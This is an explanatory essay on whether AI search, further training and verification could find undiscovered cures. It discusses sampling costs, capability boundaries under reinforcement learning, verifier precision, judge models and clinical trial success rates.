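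Singh and Singh applied this to four sets of results from Brown and colleagues. With 16 attempts per problem, a range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts fitted the data, and the highest was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the set. With 64 attempts per problem, the uncertainty fell to about 3% for two sets of mathematics problems, so good forecasts of an average are sometimes possible. But on the word problems, a forecast based on a beta distribution underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. In programming, the model failed 87 of 140 problems on all 10,000 attempts, so it is unknown whether it would ever solve them.

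A disease without a cure also differs from all these problems because nobody knows whether it has a cure that a person could find. People build benchmarks, even the hardest ones, from questions that someone has already answered.

Improving the model can help a search far more than increasing the budget. If a new model raises p from one in a trillion to one in a million, the cost falls from $30 billion to $30,000. Stronger models may also gain more from repeated attempts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that, on a programming test, extra attempts raised success rates faster for models trained with more compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that extra attempts help models of moderate skill most, since a very weak model mostly repeats its failures and a very strong one has few problems left to solve.

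### Longer attempts

A searcher can also run longer attempts instead of more of them. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets than usual on five tests. The models could submit many answers, and on most tests a problem counted as solved if any answer was right. The table shows three of the tests.

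| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The HealthBench result is weak evidence about cures because none of the test's tasks is to discover a treatment. HealthBench scores a model's replies in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked knowledge that more thinking could not supply, or that the scoring or set-up may have hidden an improvement.

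Dividing the same total budget among ten independent runs raised the share of HealthBench cases in which at least one answer reached the researchers' pass mark from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it made little difference on average, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Repeated attempts are better suited to questions that a model answers quickly than to hard proofs, which may need one long attempt.

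Some gains from repetition don't come from a wider search. In *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a blank answer to 51% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam because it used up its limit of 16,000 tokens while reasoning. Five attempts made it likely that at least one would finish within the limit. Prompting the model to stop and answer might have achieved much of the same improvement with less computation.

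### Letting software ask the questions

Repeating a question is no use if it never leads the model to the right idea. Gwern's essay *LLM Daydreaming* suggests that software could come up with new questions by running the following loop:

1. The software picks two concepts at random from a store of facts.
2. A model looks for a link between them that isn't obvious. For example, the prompt asks whether they represent a similar problem in different fields, or whether they contradict each other in a revealing way.
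3. A model acting as a critic scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software adds the best ideas to the store, so that it can later combine them with other concepts.

Gwern got the idea for the loop from the way people suddenly think of something unrelated to what they are doing, and guesses that the brain tests many pairs of memories in the background. The loop relies on the assumption that good ideas are easier to recognise than to produce, just as a pun is easier to laugh at than to invent.

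The fourth step lets the loop build ideas that involve more than two concepts. If it links fish oil to thinner blood and stores the result, a later draw may combine that result with Raynaud's. Gwern therefore thinks the software can skip larger groups, since groups in which no pair is interesting are probably too rare to matter. That may be wrong for some diseases. If a treatment needed three drugs and no two of them did anything together, none of the pairs would be worth storing.

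In the thirteenth century, Ramon Llull designed a machine that used rotating disks to combine concepts such as goodness, power and glory, because he believed that studying every combination would help people understand a subject. *The Ramon Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation* (2025) describes a modern version in which a language model turns combinations of a theme, a field and a method into research ideas.

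Gwern estimates very roughly that constant daydreaming might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use. A complete search of n concepts would cover n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 5 billion pairs for 100,000 concepts. The table estimates the cost, again assuming one cent per question.

| What the software tries | Questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One disease with each of 100,000 concepts | 100,000 | $1,000 |
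| Every pair of concepts | 5 billion | $50 million |
| One disease with every pair of concepts | 5 billion | $50 million |
| Every group of three concepts | 167 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

A search limited to one disease can be very cheap. Gwern worries that trying to save money by choosing relevant concepts would exclude the remote ones that matter most. Limiting the search by disease avoids this problem because the software still pairs the disease with every other concept. A $1,000 search on Raynaud's would include a question about fish oil.

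These costs apply only if the model always identifies the link when given the right pair. If it does so only 10% of the time, it needs 29 attempts at each pair for a 95% chance of finding the link, and the search through all pairs costs about $1.5 billion. The critic and any laboratory work would cost extra. If the critic wrongly approves one worthless pair in 100,000, the full search produces about 50,000 false leads.

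Current models are good at inventing connections. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called KOMBINE, in which participants connect unrelated things. One model connected radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", the painter Vincent van Gogh and his picture *The Starry Night*. The test has covered 35 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 75 people. The people scored below nearly every model. This supports Scott Alexander's reply to Patel that people are not good at noticing such connections either.

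However, a link between radio and the Milky Way doesn't predict anything testable. Wren found that almost any two medical terms are connected in two steps, so a model that can always find a connection may be worse for this purpose than one that often reports none.

Using several models doesn't fully solve the problem of repeated ideas. In KOMBINE, about one in five of the new concepts a model invented shared properties with one that another model invented for the same item. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as models from different companies. Ten models therefore search fewer than ten times as many new possibilities as one model.

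### Blind search and guided search

The estimates so far are for blind search, in which a failure has no effect on what the searcher tries next. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has 10 billion possible settings, and someone who tries them blindly will need about 5 billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 100 attempts are enough. Each additional dial then adds at most ten attempts, whereas in a blind search it multiplies the number of attempts by ten.

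Fajgenbaum's blood tests guided his search, so he didn't have to work through all 4,000 approved drugs. Gwern's loop is also partly guided, since it builds on its earlier ideas, but the guidance comes from the critic's opinion. If the critic is wrong about a disease, the loop will go further and further in the wrong direction.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much simple feedback helps when a model answers the same question repeatedly. In one group of runs, they told the model whether each answer was right, and in another, only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points to the success rate with feedback and 9.3 points without it. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. A message that the answer was wrong prompted the model to try something else. Feedback had no clear effect on FrontierMath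 or HealthBench.

The feedback in this experiment came from an answer key. An undiscovered cure has no answer key, and the nearest substitute is a clinical trial, which may take years to rule out one candidate. Mathematicians can get feedback much faster because Lean can check a proof step within minutes or hours. In medicine, tests on cells can provide some feedback more cheaply than trials, but they sometimes give positive results for drugs that fail in patients.

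### Questions that contain the answer

A person can greatly shorten a search by asking the right question, but that question may then contain most of the discovery. If a user asks "What might help people with Raynaud's?", the model has to find both a treatment and how it works. The question "Could fish oil help people with Raynaud's by making their blood thinner?" already supplies both, so the model only has to agree. In the extreme case, a user could type out a complete description of a cure and ask the model to repeat it, and even a model that had never read a medical paper would succeed.

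In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured how much a prompt can contribute. They gave models mathematics problems with part of a worked solution and varied how much of it they revealed, in one version by hiding a random share of the words. Accuracy rose smoothly as they revealed more, even for models that solved almost nothing without help.

The hints made up for a lack of training. In one family of models, accuracy on schoolchildren's word problems without hints stayed near zero until training reached about 10^22 operations. When the researchers showed the models half of the words in the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations, about a thousandth as many, got more than 7% right.

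We can measure a question's contribution in bits. Choosing fish oil from 100,000 concepts takes log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, and means the software doesn't have to run queries about the other 99,999. A hint of log₂ k bits can replace about k blind attempts, so 20 bits can replace about a million. A few words from an expert can therefore help more than a large computing budget.

This complicates Tabarrok's suggestion that models have made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". If a pharmacologist asks about fish oil because she already suspects that thick blood causes the attacks, she supplies most of the insight and the model helps her check it. If software asks about all 100,000 concepts without knowing which one matters, the insight comes from the model and the search. Asking them all costs only $1,000, but someone then has to judge 100,000 answers.

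## Whether further training reveals ability or adds it

Unlike hints, further training changes a model's weights. Most developers train a model further before they release it, often with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The base model is the model before this further training.

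Reinforcement learning can raise a model's test scores a great deal. The training may teach the model something new, or it may only get the model to use abilities it already had. On the second view, training cannot take a model beyond the latent capabilities of the base model. People who make the strong claim might welcome that view, since it would mean that a cure that appears after training was already in the weights. But it would also mean that no amount of such training could produce a cure that the base model lacked.

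### The capability boundary

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this set contains every problem whose answer can be written down, because softmax gives every text a probability above zero. An untrained model would therefore have the same boundary as the best trained model, and no training could widen it. Software that discards unlikely tokens avoids this result, but the boundary then depends on where the user sets the cut-off.

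A useful definition of a model's capability boundary has to state the number of attempts. With 256 attempts, for example, the boundary is the set of problems the model solves at least once, and its average pass@256 on a test is the share of the test's problems in that set.

Even then, the boundary is inexact. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will fail 64 times in a row about 53% of the time, and 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. A lucky guess can also put a problem inside the boundary. Many of these experiments use the AIME, an American mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random from that range would find the correct answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

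### Base models that catch up

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported evidence for a ceiling. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Most came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion weights. The paper tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about diagrams and other pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

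The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. The gap grew as training went on. The table shows how the results of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights changed during training, measured on 821 competition problems that the researchers had kept out of its training.

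| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two versions also solved largely the same problems. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

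Lucky guesses do not explain the pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems the models solved least often. Of 25 word problems for schoolchildren that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The pattern also held for programming problems, where guessing is very unlikely to succeed because a program has to pass a set of tests.

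Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. It can only reward answers that the model produces, and those depend on what the base model already tends to say. Attempts very unlike the base model's usual answers are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. As training makes the answers that often succeed more likely, rarer answers become less likely, including some that were right.

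One kind of training did extend the range of problems a model could solve. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on long worked solutions written by its much stronger model R1. The trained model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts the researchers tested. The smaller model might never have produced such solutions itself, so the training added something from outside. This kind of training is less useful for finding an undiscovered cure, because no stronger model has that knowledge either, although training on a stronger model's solutions could still improve how the smaller model reasons about disease.

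### What sharpening changes inside a model

Some training changes little about what a model can do. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that always picked its most likely token, and found 29 word problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. It solved all 29 at least once and was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so it could already solve these problems some of the time.

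In a related model, much of the improvement from a short period of training was in how it presented its answers. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The researchers reached 19.2% without changing the base model's weights, by adding a fixed pattern to the numbers it computes internally. After 2,000 more training steps, the share of correct answers in any format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which looks like a modest improvement in the reasoning itself.

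In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced the gain from further training to particular words. They ran the base and trained versions of a model with 4 billion weights side by side on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two versions disagreed about the most likely next token, the researchers used the trained version's choice. The base version wrote the rest, about 96% of the text.

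| Who writes the answer | Solved with one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base version alone | 10.0% |
| Base version, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base version, with about 4% of tokens from the trained version | 18.4% |
| Trained version alone | 19.3% |

The word "Alright" contains no mathematics, so the gain in the second row must come from ability that the base version already had. The third row is harder to interpret. The trained version chose roughly 250 of the 6,200 or so tokens in an average answer, probably at the points where the choice mattered most, and the base version might not have reached the right answers without those choices.

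The mixture also kept much of the variety that training tends to remove. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained version solved 61.4%. Someone making very many attempts to find a treatment might therefore do better with the base model or a mixture than with the version that scores highest on a single attempt.

Sharpening can still make an impractical search practical. Suppose training raised a model's chance of describing a cure from one in a billion per attempt to one in a thousand. The training would have added nothing under the definition with unlimited attempts, but it would have brought the cure inside the boundary under a limit of 10,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues tested about a thousand attempts or fewer on most problems, so their results are weak evidence about answers this rare.

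### Questions that need several look-ups

In the experiments so far, the models worked without tools. Zhai and colleagues argued that the ceiling might behave differently when a model can look things up, and they proposed a measure called PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of tool use. More attempts can't always make up for fewer rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model may have to search for the film to get the director's name and then search for the director. If each attempt allows only one search, the model can't make the second, however many attempts it gets.

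The researchers tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on 100 questions of this kind. Its only tool searched ten paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence. They also trained two further versions on the same 200 training questions, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating written demonstrations. The table shows how many of the 100 questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

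| Searches allowed per attempt | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 71 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

With five searches, reinforcement learning widened the boundary from 77 questions to 81, while imitation narrowed it to 73. On a single attempt, the model trained by reinforcement scored 33.5%, slightly below the base model's 36.3%. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

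The gain of four questions is weak evidence. The trained version solved five questions that the base model missed, and the base model solved one that the trained version missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the trained version would occur about 11% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that did not involve the tool, each version solved three that the other missed, which gives an idea of how many results differ by chance. A copy saved shortly before the end of training solved only 78 of the look-up questions.

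The difference between reinforcement and imitation is better supported. The version trained by reinforcement correctly answered nine questions that the version trained by imitation missed, and the reverse happened on one question. Chance would produce such a split about 1% of the time. But the researchers trained only one version of each kind, both from the same model, and a second run might turn out differently.

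Zhai and colleagues say that the base model could not solve the gained questions "at any sampling budget", but 64 attempts can't show that. Their own explanation is also evidence against it. They conclude that reinforcement learning shifted probability among strategies that the base model already used, without adding many new ones. In all five cases, the base model's first search found the right name, but the model then picked the wrong name, repeated its first question or wrote a poor second query. A model that fails in this way would probably succeed with enough attempts.

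Imitation failed in this experiment but succeeded with DeepSeek's worked solutions, perhaps because the demonstrations differed in content. R1's solutions were long and varied, whereas those in this experiment followed a simple template. After imitating the template solutions, the model tried an average of 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at each question, compared with 40 for the base model and about 45 after reinforcement learning.

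A second search helped the base model more than reinforcement learning did, because it let the model answer nine more questions. For a disease, the equivalent might be letting the model read one more paper or run one more test after seeing the result of the last.

### Problems that a model never solves

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a particular weakness with the hardest problems. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt i gets a score r that is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The software then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

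advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from its scores on that problem.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. For eight attempts and a p of 1%, this is about 8%. If p is one in a million, the model learns from only about one group in 125,000, or one per million attempts. Practising on an unsolved problem therefore doesn't bring the first success any sooner than blind sampling. Practice can help only after the first success, or if practice on other problems raises p for this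 one.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this obstacle with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They repeated the following steps three times:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows how hard each problem is for that model.
2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the first model solved rarely or never, and the researchers train the first model on these.
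3. The model goes through ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of a suitable difficulty.

Across three mathematics tests, this curriculum raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed to solve it. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

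The results behind the averages differ widely between models. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut one Llama model's score on a test of 500 problems from 73.6% to 55.4%. But it raised the score of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. So the ceiling that Yue and colleagues found is common but not universal, even for training without a teacher. Mingjie Liu and colleagues had also reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can widen the boundary if it continues long enough.

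Cai and colleagues compared their models with the base models and with models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with models trained only on the teacher's solutions. So despite its title, the paper doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone produced the 9.8-point gain. The teacher's solutions may account for much of it, even though there were few of them. Nobody could write such a solution for a disease without a known cure. A developer could instead build a curriculum from past discoveries and hope that the skill carries over.

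### How few weights need to change

Another way to tell revealing from adding is to limit how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained only a randomly chosen set of a model's weights. They compared the results with full fine-tuning, in which further training on examples of a task can change every weight. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training between thousands and tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held for several kinds of task and for models of different sizes and families.

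A hundred weights, each stored as 16 binary digits, can hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of text. They would hold only 200 bits at the rate Allen-Zhu and Li measured, which was 2 bits of fact per weight. That is far too little to teach a model a subject, so most of what the model needed must have been in its other weights already. The trained weights gave access to it.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a model with 8 billion weights to 91% accuracy on grade-school math word problems by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training by imitation needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same accuracy. One likely reason is that a model trained to imitate a solution also has to learn its wording, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

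The number of trained weights is a rough measure, because a weight may carry more or less information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information more directly. For each training example, they note how many bits the model would still need to identify the right answer just before it trains on that example. From this they subtract the average number of bits that the finished model needs for a new example, and they add up the differences:

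excess description length = sum over examples of (bits needed before training on the example − bits the finished model needs on average)

Suppose a task consists of yes-or-no questions. The model starts by guessing, so it needs 1 bit per answer, and the finished model needs 0.1 bits. If the model guesses for ten examples and then suddenly learns the task, the total is 10 × 0.9, or 9 bits. If it guesses for 1,000 examples first, the total is 900 bits. The two models would have scored the same before training, although the first was much closer to having the ability. *Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to real models and found that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, in many cases only a few bits from a single example.

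This reasoning works for broad skills but can fail for a single fact, and the identity of a cure may be one. The 26 bytes in the experiment by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues are 208 bits. That is too little to teach arithmetic but enough to single out one of 10^60 possible molecules, which takes about 199 bits. If a model names a cure after a tiny amount of further training, the size of the change does not show whether the training revealed the cure or supplied it. Finding out would require checking whether the training examples pointed to that drug.

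### A ceiling that moves

A model with fixed weights has a ceiling for any given number and length of attempts, set of tools and method of sampling answers. Changing any of these can move the ceiling. A second search moved it by nine questions in a hundred for the model that Zhai and colleagues tested, and feedback moved it on one of the tests that McFadyen and colleagues ran. Training can lower it, as in most of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, or raise it, as the curriculum did. Models trained further from a base model can therefore exceed its ceiling, and a cure that nobody can get out of today's model may be within reach of the next version.

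But not every such improvement supports the strong claim. Allowing any further training would remove the ceiling again, because a developer could wait until someone discovers a cure, train the model on the announcement and then get the cure from it. Making a model start with "Alright" clearly reveals an ability it already had, while training it on a discoverer's paper clearly adds something new. Reinforcement learning can do either, depending on where the rewards come from.

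Checking a proof by computer adds no evidence, whereas a laboratory's pass-or-fail result on a proposed drug adds up to one bit. If a model learned from a million such laboratory results and then proposed a cure, some of the credit would belong to the experiments.

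## Telling a cure from a plausible wrong answer

A search is no more useful than its verifier, which is whatever is used to check whether a proposed answer is right. The verifier may be a proof checker, another model, a laboratory test or a clinical trial.

### One cure among a million proposals

Suppose a model has made a million proposals for treating a disease, and exactly one of them is a cure. A check has a 90% chance of passing the cure and a 1% chance of passing each false proposal. About 10,000 false proposals would pass, so a proposal picked at random from those that passed would have only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being the cure.

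The check improved the odds by a factor of 90, but they started at one in a million. Let b be the share of proposals that are true, T the share of true proposals that pass, and F the share of false proposals that pass. The share of passing proposals that are true, called the precision, is then:

precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

Precision is above one half only if bT is larger than (1 − b)F. When cures are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so the false-pass rate F must be below about bT. In the example, the check must pass fewer than about 0.9 of every million false proposals. For a precision of 90%, it could pass only about one in every 10 million. High precision therefore requires a false-pass rate well below the share of proposals that are true.

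The result depends heavily on the share of proposals that would work, which nobody knows for a real disease. If 1,000 of the million proposals would work, the same check produces a list in which about one proposal in 12 works, and a laboratory could start testing the list.

Several mediocre checks can also replace one excellent check. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) model drug research and show that each check multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad ones by T/F. Three checks like the one in the example, applied one after another, would leave about one false proposal, and the cure would have a 73% chance of passing all three. This works only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. Scannell and Bosley found that a second check can even lower precision if its results closely follow those of the first but poorly predict what happens in patients.

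### Why more attempts can stop helping

A common way to use a verifier is to keep sampling answers until one passes. With a perfect verifier, more attempts can only help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for imperfect ones. As before, p is the chance that one attempt is right. Let s be the chance that it passes the check, rightly or wrongly. If someone makes N attempts and picks at random from those that pass, then:

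chance of picking a right answer = (pT / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the precision, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. With the numbers from the example, 300 attempts bring the second factor to 95%, and the other 999,700 barely change the result. Someone who sends every passing answer to a better test does gain from further attempts, but has to pay for all those tests.

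Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the few tests that come with each problem as the verifier, then used a much larger set of tests to find which of the passing programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

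A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models would not have matched the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a single attempt.

The researchers then weighed the harm from wrong programs that passed against the benefit of right ones. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models in this test, even with nothing deducted for the attempts themselves. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and a program that passed on one of the remaining hard problems was more likely to be wrong. If the harm was large enough, it was best to make no attempts. With more attempts, results worsened much more slowly for some models than for others, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

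A disease that researchers have failed to cure for decades is probably one of the hard problems. If a model's proposal passes a check only after thousands of others have failed, those failures are evidence that right answers are rare, which is a reason to distrust the proposal that passed.

Iyengar repeated the HumanEval analysis with 17 models and found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This can be consistent with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that were wrong rather than the share of wrong programs that passed. Suppose a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 programs right and a weak one gets 50 right. At Iyengar's rates, 31 of the strong model's wrong programs would pass, making up about 3% of all its passing programs. For the weak model, 14 wrong programs would pass,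 making up 22% of its passing programs.

The strong model is more trustworthy here because it is usually right. It loses that advantage on a disease for which it is almost always wrong, and its mistakes are more convincing.

### Judges that make the same mistake

Models can check each other's answers, and judging an answer takes about as much computation as producing one. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judge models on another model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If judges accepted wrong proposals for cures at the same rate, about half a million of the million proposals in the earlier example would pass.

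Asking more judges didn't help. When Iyengar took the majority of nine verdicts, acceptance rose to 95.5% for right answers and 53% for wrong ones. The judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, and a third of all wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts worked better than one, reducing the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 attempts per question, raising the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

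Choosing the model's most common answer has a similar weakness. With up to 10,000 attempts per problem, one of Meta's Llama 3 models solved 98% of a set of mathematics problems at least once, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. An undiscovered cure is likely to be an uncommon answer, so this method would usually reject it.

Strict judges can also do harm. In one test, an AI agent with one attempt at each software fault fixed 32.5% of them. When a judge model could reject its repairs, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and the agent could not try again.

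Judges trained on the same medical journals may share the journals' errors. If the published trials of a drug are misleadingly positive, eight models trained on them could all recommend it.

### From proof checkers to clinical trials

Proof checkers are among the few verifiers that never pass a wrong answer, according to Stroebl and colleagues. A person still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one they meant. If the checker rejects a valid proof, for instance because it runs out of time, this does little harm because the model can try again.

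Medicine has no such checker, and its cheaper tests often fail to predict what happens in patients. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, covers 1,257 studies that tested treatments on small rodents with acute injuries. About 20% led to human trials. Among 83 drug treatments that reached human trials and had known outcomes, only three were new drugs that won approval for the use tested in the animals. Four more were successes with caveats, and 29 had approval for some other use. Developers of some of the rest may have run out of money before getting a clear answer, so these figures don't purely measure how often the animal tests were wrong.

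The record in Alzheimer's disease is even worse. According to *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for "ex vivo clinical trials"*, companies and universities tested 230 compounds with known outcomes between 2002 and 2012, and 229 failed. Most of these worked no better than a placebo or were too toxic. Companies rarely pay for a human trial unless earlier tests look promising, so those tests were probably wrong about most of these compounds.

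Large clinical trials are much more reliable. Researchers usually design a Phase 3 trial so that a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to help. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* notes that regulators usually require at least two successful trials. If the trials are independent, a useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. If all 10,000 false proposals in the example went through two such trials, about six would pass both.

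The table compares these verifiers. The trial costs and times come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). The figures for cell tests are only rough orders of magnitude.

| Verifier | Cost | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Computer time | Minutes to hours | No false passes |
| Running code against tests | Almost nothing | Seconds | 1.5% to 31% of wrong programs passed on HumanEval |
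| Model as judge | About one model answer | Seconds to minutes | 51% of wrong mathematics answers passed |
| Test on cells | Around a dollar per substance in a large automated screen | Days | Rarely compared with results in patients |
| Animal study | Part of $11.8 million for all work before human trials | Part of 31 months | 3 of 83 rodent-tested drugs became new drugs for the same use |
| Clinical trials, all phases | $117 million per drug | Many years | About 1 useless drug in 1,600 passes two Phase 3 trials |

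### Success rates and costs of each phase

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for every phase, covering 10,954 drug programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug for one disease. The table combines those rates with average costs and durations from Sertkaya and colleagues, who used data from 2000 to 2018 and reported costs in 2018 dollars. The phases partly overlap, so their durations do not add up to the total time.

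| Stage | Success rate | Cost per drug | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | $7.1 million | 28 months |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | $21.0 million | 34 months |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | $89.3 million | 38 months |
| FDA review | 91.8% | $2.6 million | 16 months |

Together, these rates mean that 6.7% of programmes that enter Phase 1 end in approval. The FDA's rounder figures put more of the failures in Phase 3 but give nearly the same overall approval rate. That rate varies by field, from 4.5% for respiratory diseases to 19.1% for blood diseases, and is 4.7% for cancer.

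Chancellor points out that companies often abandon drugs because they no longer expect to make money from them, so a failure doesn't always mean that the drug didn't work. The Phase 1 success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies began to look for signs of benefit earlier and to drop weak drugs sooner, so a falling success rate can be a sign of better testing.

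The costs are also uncertain. Published median estimates for a single Phase 3 trial range from $19 million to $200 million. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated the cost of one new drug at $173 million, or $516 million including failed drugs. The estimate rose to $879 million when they also counted what investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

Trials are not getting faster. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the waits between trials had grown by three months. Elicit says that when a company aims a drug at the wrong part of a disease's biology, the choice looks right until the Phase 2 results arrive three to five years later.

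### Where discovery has sped up

If the difficulty of checking limits what AI can discover, discovery should have sped up most in fields where answers are easy to check. In an August 2026 note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted public discoveries over time and looked for a change around January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

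The rise was sharpest for security flaws in software. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Microsoft was on course for about 2.5 times its 2025 total, although only 1.3% of its disclosures mentioned AI. Some of the rise consists of less important discoveries, because serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones, and lists of flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly.

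METR found what it called weak evidence of acceleration in mathematics, though this is harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a paper is not necessarily a discovery. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists.

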